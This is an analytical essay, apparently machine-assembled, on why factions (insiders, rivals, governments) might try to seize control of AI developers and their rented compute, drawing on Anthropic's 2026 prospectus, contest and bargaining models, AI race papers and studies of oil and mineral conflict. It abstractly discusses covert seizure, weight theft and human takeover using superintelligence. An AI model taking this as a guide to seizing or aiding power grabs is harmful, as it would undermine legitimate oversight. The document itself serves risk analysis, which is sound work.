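# Incentives to Seize Control of AI Developers and Their Compute

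## Who controls an AI developer and what it means to seize one

An AI developer is an organisation that trains and runs the most capable AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI are built around that work, and Google does it inside a much larger business. A government project that did the same work would also count. Few such organisations exist, and all depend on very large amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models.

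A seizure attempt is an effort to take control of an organisation against the will of those who control it. It can be legal, like a shareholder revolt, or illegal, like an armed raid. The question is whether the growing value of AI makes such attempts more likely. Researchers have studied similar questions for decades in civil wars over oil and diamonds, in coups and in fights over companies. How far their findings apply to AI developers depends on what a developer has and who can give orders in it.

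Anthropic is the best documented case. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* noted that it was the first standalone frontier AI developer to list its shares. Because of the listing, US regulators required it to publish a prospectus (Form S-1) in October 2026.

### What a developer owns and what it rents

A developer's main asset is its model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and copying the file doesn't remove the original. The developer also owns the code its staff use to train and serve models, but it doesn't own the staff, who can resign. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

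Anthropic owns almost none of the physical infrastructure it uses. It rents its chips, buildings and power. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its chip leases from Broadcom run five years, while some of its power and facility agreements run 20. Anthropic also has a programme for setting up its own data centres, Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that even in this programme, outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them.

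Anthropic's compute contracts are large and mostly rigid. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists commitments of about $161.2 billion in rent to Broadcom, at least $114.5 billion to Google, at least $110 billion to Amazon, and up to $120.5 billion to the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX for the use of Nvidia chips. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. By contrast, either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in January and March 2027. Reported totals differ because they cover different sets of contracts. The newest, from the amended prospectus of 2 November, is about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50,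 breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

So a group that gained control of Anthropic would acquire a right to use compute only for as long as it kept paying and the providers honoured their contracts. Google, by contrast, owns data centres as well as models. This difference matters because developers need compute to build new models as well as to serve customers. According to Tom's Hardware, less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Someone with only a copy of the current weights would lack the compute to produce the next model.

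### The layers of control

In an ordinary company, whoever holds a majority of the shareholders' votes can elect directors and can approve or block a merger, but cannot give instructions to engineers. At Anthropic, a buyer cannot even get that majority, because the public's Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters and a single special share carries the other 50.1%. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the special share, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four people can therefore direct the majority. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but the shares they receive carry no votes except where the law requires them. The founders can lose their control if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day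 transition then begins, after which the special share is redeemed for nothing, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and it must normally approve a sale of the company or a very large contract. Anthropic's board has seven seats. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, fills four of them and can remove the directors it has chosen. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, with employees' votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Employees could therefore decide a dispute between the trust and the founders. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic has defended the arrangement by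 arguing that reducing AI's risks requires control and capital to be held by fewer people. The structure prevents a hostile takeover through the stock market. It also gives a small number of people the decisive votes, so their agreement with one another matters more than it would in a company with thousands of voting owners.

The chief executive decides day to day who gets compute, which model to train, when to release it and whom to hire. That authority lasts as long as the board's support, and it can change hands quickly. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, announced in November 2026 that its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Five days later the company reported its quarterly results under an interim chief executive. Huang resigned, though, and a chief executive who refused to go might take much of the staff with them.

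Staff with technical access have no formal authority over the company, but they carry out every order that affects the models. They start and stop training runs, change the code and decide in practice who can log in. They can block an order by refusing it or by quitting. Some may also be able to copy material without authorization, which gives them a power the board lacks.

Cloud companies also have power over an AI developer because they own the data centres and chips on which its models run, as Kahn (2026) reports of Anthropic in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. They cannot order a developer to train a particular model, but they can delay new capacity, decline to renew a contract, or in the extreme case cut off service and argue about the contract afterwards. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, might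 put their own compute needs first and might learn about its business from its usage. Forlini adds that the same companies are also its investors and customers. Cloud companies depend on developers too, because they need the income from renting out their data centres. In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 chips, three months after Musk had posted that Anthropic "hates Western civilisation", as a column in Daily Maverick recounts.

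Chip suppliers have less direct control over a developer. They can refuse or delay the next delivery but have little control over chips already installed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic named its dependence on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes advanced chips in Taiwan, as a significant vulnerability. A blockade or an earthquake there would affect every developer that relies on the same factories.

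The host state is the state under whose law and force a developer operates. The other layers of control depend on it because votes and leases count only if courts would enforce them. A government can order a developer to hand over information, forbid an export, block a merger, or take over the company, legally or illegally. The state does not always act as one body, since a court can strike down a ministry's order.

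Across these layers, more parties can block an action than can order one. For example, founders who can outvote everyone else still cannot run a model in a building whose owner has locked them out.

### Factions and four kinds of seizure

A faction is a group that acts together to gain control. It is internal if its members already have a role in the organisation, as directors or engineers do, and external if they do not, as with a rival company or a foreign government. In practice the two overlap, because outsiders recruit insiders. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the threats Anthropic lists to its confidential data include states and their hackers, insiders with access, applicants who hide their identity to get hired, and employees who hand over information under pressure.

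Factions can try to seize an AI developer in four broad ways. One is a lawful contest for votes or board seats. This counts as a seizure attempt because the incumbents oppose it, but the winner takes over with the courts' backing, and the leases and customer contracts stay in force. Anthropic's share structure makes this nearly impossible for outsiders, but people who already hold votes or seats can still try it.

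A government can also take control of a developer by compulsion, and it may not need to own any shares to do so. Its measures can range from a binding order about what the developer may do with its models to outright nationalisation.

Stealing a copy of a model fits the definition least well, because the developer keeps its own copy and continues to operate. It still belongs in the list because a faction choosing among routes would compare it with the others, as a way to get part of what a developer has without having to run the organisation.

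The remaining kind of seizure is carried out by force or in secret: occupying premises, threatening the people in charge, or secretly gaining control of staff or systems. The seizer has no legal claim to the developer and must expect landlords, staff and the host state to resist once they find out. Real cases can combine these kinds; for example, a government might threaten prosecution to win a boardroom vote.

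Attempts to seize an AI developer can become more common while successful seizures hold steady or become rarer. Suppose that a rise in the developer's value doubles the number of attempts while better defences halve each attempt's chance of success. The expected number of successful seizures stays the same, but there is twice as much fighting over the organisation. Historians and journalists can count launched coups and takeover bids, but plans that people dropped because the defences looked too strong usually leave no trace.

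Seizing a developer also differs from using AI to seize a state, which means illegitimately replacing those who govern or removing the limits on them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, among the great challenges of advanced AI. Someone who controlled a developer could use it to attempt such a takeover, but either act can happen without the other. A chief executive could turn the company's models against the government without having to seize the company first, and a faction might capture a developer only for its profits. The two acts also have different opponents and quite possibly different chances of success.

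### The size of the prize

The prize, written V, is what control of the organisation is worth to whoever holds it. Nobody can observe V directly, but related figures such as revenue and valuation are public. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter and well over three times its revenue for all of 2025. OpenAI's reached $10 billion, up nearly 50%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Investors were putting money into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, valuing it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting the shares that staff and lenders have a right to receive. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close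 17% above IPO price*), which raises those valuations to roughly $1.3 trillion and $1.75 trillion.

The sums spent on chips and buildings are of the same order. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to late October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) were on track to spend $660 billion to $690 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Daily Maverick.

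A market valuation is a poor measure of V. People who buy Anthropic's public shares pay for part of its future profits and get no control, so the share price does not include the value of control. A government that wanted the models for its army might value control at far more than the market valuation, while a thief who could not sell openly to Anthropic's customers might get only a small fraction of that valuation.

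Still, V has almost certainly risen, which could either encourage or deter attempts at seizure. A more valuable developer is a more attractive target (the prize effect), but it also generates more income, which strengthens whichever side receives it (the capacity effect). Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, enough to fund extensive security, legal defence and salaries high enough to make staff reluctant to risk their jobs. But not all the income from AI goes to the people defending the developer. Some goes to the landlords as rent and to the host state as tax, and some makes individual founders and employees rich enough to finance a faction of their own. Whether a larger prize leads to more attempts depends on how the income is divided, and on how a would-be seizer weighs the prize against the odds of success, the consequences of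 failure and the value of what it already has.

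## When a larger prize makes an attempt more likely

A faction that is thinking about a seizure compares a gamble with what it already has. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, and r the retained share, meaning the fraction of the prize V that survives the seizure and that the seizer can keep. L is the loss if the attempt fails, such as a prison sentence. C is the cost of trying, which the faction pays either way, and S is what it expects to get if it does nothing. A faction that judges gambles by their average result will make the attempt when

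p·r·V − (1 − p)·L − C > S.

Rearranging this shows that an attempt is worthwhile only if p, the chance of success, exceeds (S + C + L) / (r·V + L). Suppose that r is one half and that, in billions of dollars, V is 100, L is 40, C is 5 and S is 10. Then the faction needs a 61% chance of success. If V doubles and nothing else changes, the prize effect lowers the required chance to 39%.

In practice, S and p may change when V rises. If the members of the faction own shares in the developer, S rises along with V. If S doubles to 20, the faction needs a 46% chance instead of 39%. A richer developer can also pay for better security and lawyers, which lowers p. A faction with a 50% chance would hold back when V is 100 and go ahead when V is 200. But if the developer has used its extra income to cut that chance to 40%, the faction also holds back when V is 200.

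So the effect of V has no fixed sign. If r, L and C stay the same, a small rise in V changes the net gain from an attempt by

p·r + (r·V + L)·(change in p) − (change in S),

where both changes are per unit of V. The first term is the prize effect and is always positive. The second is the capacity effect, and is negative if the income strengthens the holder. Researchers on civil war try to separate these two by comparing onshore oil, which rebels can capture, with offshore oil, which pays for an army but is hard to reach. The third term depends on who the faction is. A founder gets richer by waiting as the developer grows, whereas a dismissed employee with no shares gets nothing.

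For a very large prize, fixed losses and costs stop mattering much. An attempt is then worthwhile for the faction if p times r is more than the fraction of the prize it would get anyway. Someone who owns 2% of a developer and could keep half of its value after a seizure would need just over a 4% chance of success. This reasoning suits a government better than a person, because a person's tenth billion dollars adds little to their life, while twenty years in prison is as bad as it was before the developer's value rose.

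### The fight over a larger prize

So far p has been fixed, but both sides can spend money and effort to change it. Economists call this a contest. Corchón's *The theory of contests* defines a contest by its contenders, the efforts open to them, the cost of those efforts, the prize, and a contest success function, which is a formula that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. In the simplest version, which the economist Gordon Tullock popularized in work on lobbying, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

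Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, give a version for sides of unequal strength, since a defender usually has an advantage. Let h be the holder's strength and c the challenger's, with h + c = 1. Strength here means how much a unit of effort achieves. A holder whom the courts recognise as the owner, and whose staff are loyal, gets more out of each dollar. If the holder spends G and the challenger spends g, the challenger's chance of winning is

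p = c·g / (h·G + c·g).

The challenger chooses g to maximize p·V − g. One more unit of effort raises p by h·c·G / (h·G + c·g)², so the challenger adds effort until V times that amount equals 1. The holder's condition is the same but with g in the numerator instead of G, so both conditions can hold only if G = g. Substituting G = g and h + c = 1 into either condition gives an effort of h·c·V for each side. The challenger then wins with probability c, and its expected gain after subtracting its effort is c²·V.

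| Prize V | Holder's strength | Challenger's strength | Each side spends | Challenger's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 5.8 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 32 | 8 |

If the prize doubles and strengths stay the same, spending on the fight doubles too. If the holder turns its extra income into strength, so that the challenger's strength falls to 0.05, each side spends slightly more than at the start, but the challenger expects to gain half as much. If the challenger's strength falls to 0.03, both spending and its expected gain are lower than at the start. When the prize doubles, the challenger's gain shrinks once its strength drops below about 0.071, but spending shrinks only below about 0.047. Between those two values, the larger prize increases spending on a fight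 but gives the challenger less reason to start one.

In the last row, the income strengthens the challenger instead, as it could if the challenger were a cloud company or the host state.

The contest on its own always involves some fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that it cannot be an equilibrium for both sides to spend nothing, because either could then win everything with a tiny effort. Real factions often do nothing, because they also face L and have S to lose. Suppose L and S together amount to a fixed 0.75 in the table's units. The challenger in the first row expects to gain 1 from the contest, so it makes the attempt. In the third row the prize is twice as large, but the challenger expects to gain only 0.5 and does nothing.

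A low retained share also weakens the challenger considerably. If the challenger in the first row could keep only half of the prize, it would have less reason to spend, and would spend 2.5 against the holder's 5.0. Its chance of winning would fall from 10% to about 5%, and its expected net gain from 1 to 0.14. If the developer then became twice as valuable to its holder but not to the challenger, the challenger would spend only 1.3 and its chance would fall below 3%. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, call the value that a contender places on the prize its motivation, and review work showing that strength and motivation can make up for each other. They also report a finding by Hillman and Riley that contenders who value the prize less may stay out altogether. So it matters a great deal whether a seizer could use the value that a developer gains.

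A holder can be richer than its challenger and still not outspend it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a result that Jack Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. In a model where each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over them, the poorer side puts a larger fraction into fighting, and the two sides can end up equally well armed. In the simplest case, they are equally armed only if the poorer side has more than a third of the richer side's resources. Few factions inside a company like Anthropic have close to a third of its resources, but a government or a rival developer could.

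Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions when they wrote in 2007. The numbers above therefore show the direction of each effect, but not how many people will try to take over a real company.

### Why the holder does not simply pay the challenger off

Fighting wastes resources, so both sides could do better by agreeing in advance on a settlement. Suppose the prize is 100, a faction has a 10% chance of taking it, and a fight would destroy a fifth of it. On average, a fight would leave the faction with 8 and the holder with 72. If the holder pays the faction 8 not to fight, the faction is no worse off and the holder keeps 92. The holder gains the 20 that the fight would have destroyed. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that such settlements are available to rational states under very broad conditions. Powell (2006) shows in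 *War as a Commitment Problem* that when both sides know all the facts, the holder prefers paying to fighting however large the payment has to be.

If the prize doubles to 200, the payment doubles to 16 and a deal is still better for both sides, so a valuable prize alone does not explain a fight. In a company, the deal might include shares, a board seat or generous severance. A government might accept a contract on good terms.

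A fight may start because the holder does not know how strong the challenger is. The holder may offer too little because a larger offer would concede more than necessary if the challenger turned out to be weak. This could easily happen with AI, because developers keep much of their work secret. But Powell argues that ignorance poorly explains long conflicts, since after a few years each side knows what the other can do.

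Two rivals for control of a company may have agreements that both prefer to a fight, even though the company has only one chief executive. Powell argues that this is true of two claimants to anything indivisible. For example, they could draw lots, weighted by their chances of winning a fight, and avoid the losses from fighting. This would work only if the loser honoured the result.

This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it once power shifts. Suppose control of a developer yields 100 a year for ten years. A faction has a 40% chance of seizing it now, but after this year that chance will drop to 5%, perhaps because the holder is replacing staff who support the faction. A fight would destroy a tenth of the remaining value, so attempting a seizure now is worth 0.4 × 900 = 360 to the faction.

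The holder would like to promise the faction 360 over the ten years. But next year, with 900 of value remaining, the holder could get about 770 by fighting, so it would not accept less. That leaves the faction at most 130 from the later years and 100 from this year. This total of 230 is less than 360, so the faction attacks now, even though both sides can see that a deal would be better. If the faction's chance of winning were going to drop only to 38%, the holder could get about 502 by fighting next year. That would leave the faction as much as 498, including this year's 100, so the deal could hold.

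The bargain breaks down because power shifts quickly. Doubling every value in the example does not change who attacks. Powell shows that, in general, fighting breaks out when the gain in power that one side gets from waiting is larger than the total that both sides would save by not fighting. He shows that the same mechanism operates in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups and transitions to democracy, and in Fearon's account of long civil wars. In the coup setting, a group that can threaten the government today knows that it may not be able to later, so it distrusts promises that are to be kept later.

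AI developers have a partial remedy that states at war lack, because courts can enforce contracts between people inside a company. A shareholder who hands over shares today also makes the concession for later years, because the shares can't easily be taken back. The remedy works less well when the bargain is about something no contract covers, such as how the company will use a future model. It fails if one party is the host state and the courts won't rule against that state.

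Rapid progress in AI could also shift power inside a developer. Today, engineers can stop a training run by refusing to work on it. If AI systems could do their work, a refusal would achieve little, and management would have less reason to keep its promises to them. Engineers who expected this might press their demands early. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that fighting can change the two sides' positions far into the future, so a side that cares a lot about the future may fight even when settling would serve it better in the short run. This motive would be stronger if that side believed that whoever controls the leading developer in the next few years will keep control for good.

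### Attacking first out of fear

A faction that starts to fear for its place can become more likely to act even if the prize stays the same. In the first example above, a faction with S = 10 needed a 61% chance of success. Suppose it learns that the leadership plans to dismiss and prosecute its members, so that doing nothing is now worth −20. The same formula then gives 28%, so the faction could now prefer a plan it would have rejected before.

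Such an attempt is pre-emptive, because the faction is trying to avoid a loss it expects the other side to inflict. The fear need not be justified. If the leadership hears rumours of a plot and starts removing suspects, it lowers S for everyone who thinks they might be next, including people who were not plotting.

Pre-emption is most dangerous when the side that moves first gains an advantage. In Powell's model, a side is more likely to win if it attacks than if it is attacked. When a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, no peaceful division satisfies both sides if moving first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. When a fight would destroy only a twentieth, an advantage of about 5 points is enough to rule out a peaceful division. Contests for control of a company may be close to the second case, because a change of leadership can leave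 the chips and model weights unharmed.

The holder of the prize may also be the attacker. Powell notes that a state may attack if removing a threat once is cheaper than guarding against it indefinitely. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might push the United States into war or dictatorship. Similarly, a developer's leadership might dismiss a group of employees to avoid watching them for years.

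Powell also analyses leaders who start a destructive fight with an outsider because winning it would secure their position at home. Whether they fight depends on how much those in power must share with those out of power. Suppose the leaders have a 50% chance of keeping their place if they stay at peace and a 90% chance if they fight and win. They have a 70% chance of winning, and the fight destroys a fifth of the prize. If those out of power get only a tenth of the benefits, the leaders are better off fighting. If those out of power get four tenths, the leaders prefer peace, because they would give up much less by losing office. Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson similarly argue that extra revenue leads to political violence mainly where institutions let the winners keep it all.

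For an AI developer, the risk therefore depends on how much better off someone is in control than out of it, as well as on the size of V. Two developers worth the same amount could face quite different risks if one pays departing founders well and respects their shares while the other leaves them with nothing.

### What plotters give up, and whether they can trust each other

People who plot a takeover have less time for other work. The output they forgo is the opportunity cost of an attempt, and it forms part of both C and S. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model of producing and fighting, the more productive side gives up more output for each unit of effort it spends on fighting, so it tends to arm less and win less often.

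Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó extended this reasoning to a whole economy. When the price of a labour-intensive good rises, wages rise and fewer people want to fight. When the price of a capital-intensive good rises, there is more to loot but wages don't rise as much, so fighting becomes more attractive. The same increase in wealth can therefore reduce fighting in one economy and increase it in another.

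AI development mostly resembles the second case, because so much of its cost goes on chips and data centres. Its skilled staff are a large exception. They earn high pay and often own shares, so a boom in AI raises what they would give up by joining a plot. People outside the industry gain much less from a boom, and some may lose work because of AI. They would give up less by joining a plot, but they are also far less able to take over a developer.

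The calculations so far treat a faction as a single decision-maker, but a real faction is made up of people who must each decide whether to join, usually without knowing what the others will do. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied military coups in Ghana, describes a coup as a coordination game in which most officers want to end up on the winning side, so the outcome depends heavily on which side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already succeeded.

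Suppose that someone who joins a successful seizure gets 10, someone who joins a failed one loses 40, and someone who stays out gets 0. That person will join only if they think success is more than 80% likely. If the prize doubles and the reward becomes 20, the threshold falls to about 67%. A larger prize therefore helps with recruitment, but the plot still fails if each person expects the others to stay out. A group with the same grievances and the same prize may act together or do nothing, depending on what its members believe about one another, so attempts are hard to predict from V alone.

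Secrecy limits how many people a plot can include. If each member independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, a plot of 10 people has a 60% chance of staying secret, and a plot of 20 has a 36% chance. The holder of a larger prize can also pay more for information. Lawful contests for votes or board seats avoid much of this problem, because their organisers can recruit in the open.

Plotters must also agree on how to divide what they win, and they may be unable to enforce the agreement. Garfinkel and Skaperdas treat this as a second contest within the winning group. Suppose two equally strong partners seize a developer and then fight each other for it. By the formula above, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on the fight and has a one-half chance of winning, so each expects to gain a quarter. If they trusted each other to split the prize evenly, each could get half. Seizing the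 developer is therefore worth only half as much to partners who expect to fight over it afterward.

### What models of AI races find about prizes

Several papers from 2026 model how the size of a prize affects developers racing to build advanced AI. None models an attempt to seize a developer, so they apply here only by analogy.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose how much of their compute to devote to making AI more capable. Faster research improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe would wipe out all three. Each developer also has a stake that doesn't depend on who wins. When the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's final value, the developers use 8% of their compute for this research and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. When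 the prize makes up half, they use 50% and the probability is 75%. At three quarters, they use 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81%.

Gan set up the model to produce the middle case, using an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so that case is not a finding. The model does show how strongly the result responds to the prize. If a lottery awarded the same prize without regard to speed, the developers would spend only 0.33% of their compute on the research and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. A valuable prize gives developers little reason to hurry if hurrying can't help them win it, just as a developer's value gives little reason to use force if nobody can capture the developer that way.

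Sharing the prize can have a similar effect to making it harder to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Let *I* be the cost of deploying it, *a* the chance that it is safe, and *z* the fraction of its value that goes to the player who comes second. Each player rushes to deploy once the AI's value exceeds *I* / [(1 − 2*z*)·*a*]. If *I* is 10 and *a* is one half, that threshold is 20 when the second player gets nothing, 40 when they get a quarter, and 100 when they get two fifths. If the value is split equally, neither player gains by being first, so no value is high enough to make them rush.

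Tan also calculates how large the loser's share must be for the players to delay deployment until it is worthwhile for the two of them together. The minimum share is (1 − a)·D / [I + 2(1 − a)·D], where D is the harm a catastrophe would do to each player. With the numbers above and D = 100, this is 45%, close to an equal split. If the players share nothing, D does not affect when they rush, because a catastrophe would hurt both equally whoever deployed first.

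Prize sharing also has a commitment problem, because the winner has to pay after it has won. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a treaty that would redistribute the profits, but also assumes that the winner would dominate everyone else. A winner that powerful could refuse to pay. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would instead fund faster safety research from the surplus generated by the race.

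The structure of the industry matters as well as the size of the prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed, and above a critical market size firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that race or slow down depending on how the danger compares with cutoffs set partly by profits. When the danger is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two tied firms permanently at the slower pace of safety research.

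In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two racing firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did. When each firm can see immediately whether its rival has stopped, and each knows the other is rational, they stop before the danger becomes too great. If each firm thinks it quite likely that its rival would never stop, both race until disaster strikes. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly tell whether its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first.

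Some experimental evidence also suggests that people take more risks when they fear losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players in a simplified race made more unsafe choices when they were behind. The researchers found this pattern while exploring their data and had not planned to test for it. The race was also short, and unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk.

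These racing models probably overstate how much a larger prize encourages seizures, because seizing is riskier than racing. A developer that comes second in a race keeps the model it built and does not risk prison, while a seizer may damage what it takes, faces resistance from the owner, and can lose everything. Racing still affects seizures through S, since a rival or government that expects to lose the race has less to gain from waiting. A fast race also shifts power quickly, which makes it harder for the leader to buy off the others with promises.

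## What studies of natural resources and rebellion found

Most of the evidence on whether a more valuable prize leads to more fighting comes from studies of oil, minerals and crops. World markets set the prices of these goods, so their value can double without any change in a producing country's army or courts, and researchers can then measure how violence responds. The rebels in these studies want a government, a province or a mine, while a faction in the AI industry would want a company. But rebels, like any faction, compare a gamble with what they already have, so the prize, capacity and opportunity-cost effects should all apply to them.

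### Comparing one country with another

The first influential studies, by James Fearon and David Laitin in 2003 and Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler in 2004, compared countries and linked natural resources to civil war. Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2022) report in *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* that this early work generally found that wars started more often and lasted longer where there was more oil wealth. Laitin later explained the link by the prize effect, arguing that any economic motive for civil war lies in "the expectation of collecting the revenues that ownership of the state avails" (quoted in Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*).

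This method's results are hard to interpret because oil-rich countries differ from one another, and from other countries, in many ways besides oil. Iraq and Nigeria have had many conflicts, while Qatar, Norway and Gabon went 40 years without a civil conflict. Comparing Nigeria with Norway cannot separate the effect of oil from the effect of poverty or a weak police force. The threat of war can also make a country more dependent on oil. Factories close and investors leave while the wells keep pumping, so oil makes up a larger share of the economy even if it played no part in causing the war.

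Later researchers therefore followed the same places over time. They multiplied the world price of a good by how much of it a district or country produced, then checked whether fighting rose more in the heavy producers than elsewhere when the price went up. Because they compared each place with its own past, and with other places in the same year, they could rule out lasting differences between places and shocks that hit every place at once. The method picks up only what happens within a few years of a price change, so it misses slow effects like the one Mahdavy proposed in 1970, that oil income lets a government tax its people less and so weakens the state over the long term.

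### Coffee and oil in Colombia, mines in Africa

Colombia suits this method well because its civil war lasted decades and its main exports differ greatly in how much labour they need. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2008) used records of guerrilla attacks, paramilitary attacks, clashes and casualties in about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. The numbers here are from that 2008 draft, and the effects in the final 2013 article are in the same directions.

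They set out to test the Dal Bós' model. In that model, people leave ordinary work for robbery until robbers take, on average, as much as honest workers have left of their wages after theft.

Growing coffee takes a lot of labor. The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, and as a result the average coffee-growing municipality had 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes and 6% more casualties, relative to places that grew none. Wages in coffee-growing areas also fell. Both the guerrillas and the paramilitaries recruited from rural workers, and the paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the minimum wage, so recruiting became easier when coffee prices fell.

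The oil industry employs few people. The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, which led to 13% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality and 27% more in the average municipality that transported oil. Pipelines are long and hard to guard, and paramilitaries drilled holes in them and sold the oil. They also took oil money from town halls, which received royalties and other public funds. In one case, the mayors of six oil municipalities gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets. Paramilitaries could profit from oil in these ways without running an oilfield.

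Dube and Vargas also checked rival explanations. Massacres and attacks on infrastructure rose with the oil price too, which doesn't look like the work of paramilitaries hired by the government to protect the oil. Government attacks increased in both the coffee and the oil regions, so the army had not reduced its efforts. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting where coffee had lost value. Six other exports followed the same pattern, with sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco behaving like coffee, and coal and gold behaving like oil.

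For *This Mine is Mine! How Minerals Fuel Conflicts in Africa* (2017), Berman, Couttenier and colleagues divided the whole of Africa into squares of half a degree, about 55 km on a side at the equator, and matched the mining of 14 minerals with records of fighting from 1997 to 2010. Violence increased around mines when world prices rose. They estimate that the long boom in mineral prices might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries over those years.

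They also found that fighting spread to other places once an armed group controlled a mining area. Their explanation, as Andersen and colleagues report it, is that income from the mine let the group pay for a larger insurgency. Here the capacity effect helps the challenger. Income from a small first seizure funds the next one, so a faction too weak to take the whole prize may still be able to start with part of it.

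### Studies that found little or nothing

Other careful studies had different results. Lei and Michaels, whose 2014 study Andersen and colleagues review, found more internal armed conflict within four to eight years of the discovery of a giant oilfield. A large field takes roughly that long to start producing, so income may matter more to rebels than the prospect of income, though the delay alone can't prove this.

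Cotet and Tsui found no significant link between changes in a country's oil wealth and the outbreak of civil war. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman studied 118 low- and middle-income countries and 65 commodities from 1957 to 2007 and concluded that price shocks do not start new conflicts, even when the shocks are large and the country is already at high risk. Brückner and Ciccone found that civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa tended to start after commodity prices had fallen.

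These results may be compatible with the ones from Colombia. Many countries export some goods that resemble coffee and some that resemble oil. If the two kinds have opposite effects, a study that averages over all of a country's exports can produce an estimate near zero.

### Pooling 46 natural experiments

Blair and colleagues tested this possibility by combining existing studies. Their search produced 3,346 records, of which 376 measured the effect of commodity prices on armed conflict. Only 46 of those followed the same places over time and used price changes that plausibly originated outside those places. They could convert 37 of the 46 to a common scale, yielding 88 estimates. On that scale, an effect of 1 means that conflict rises by one standard deviation when the price rises by one standard deviation.

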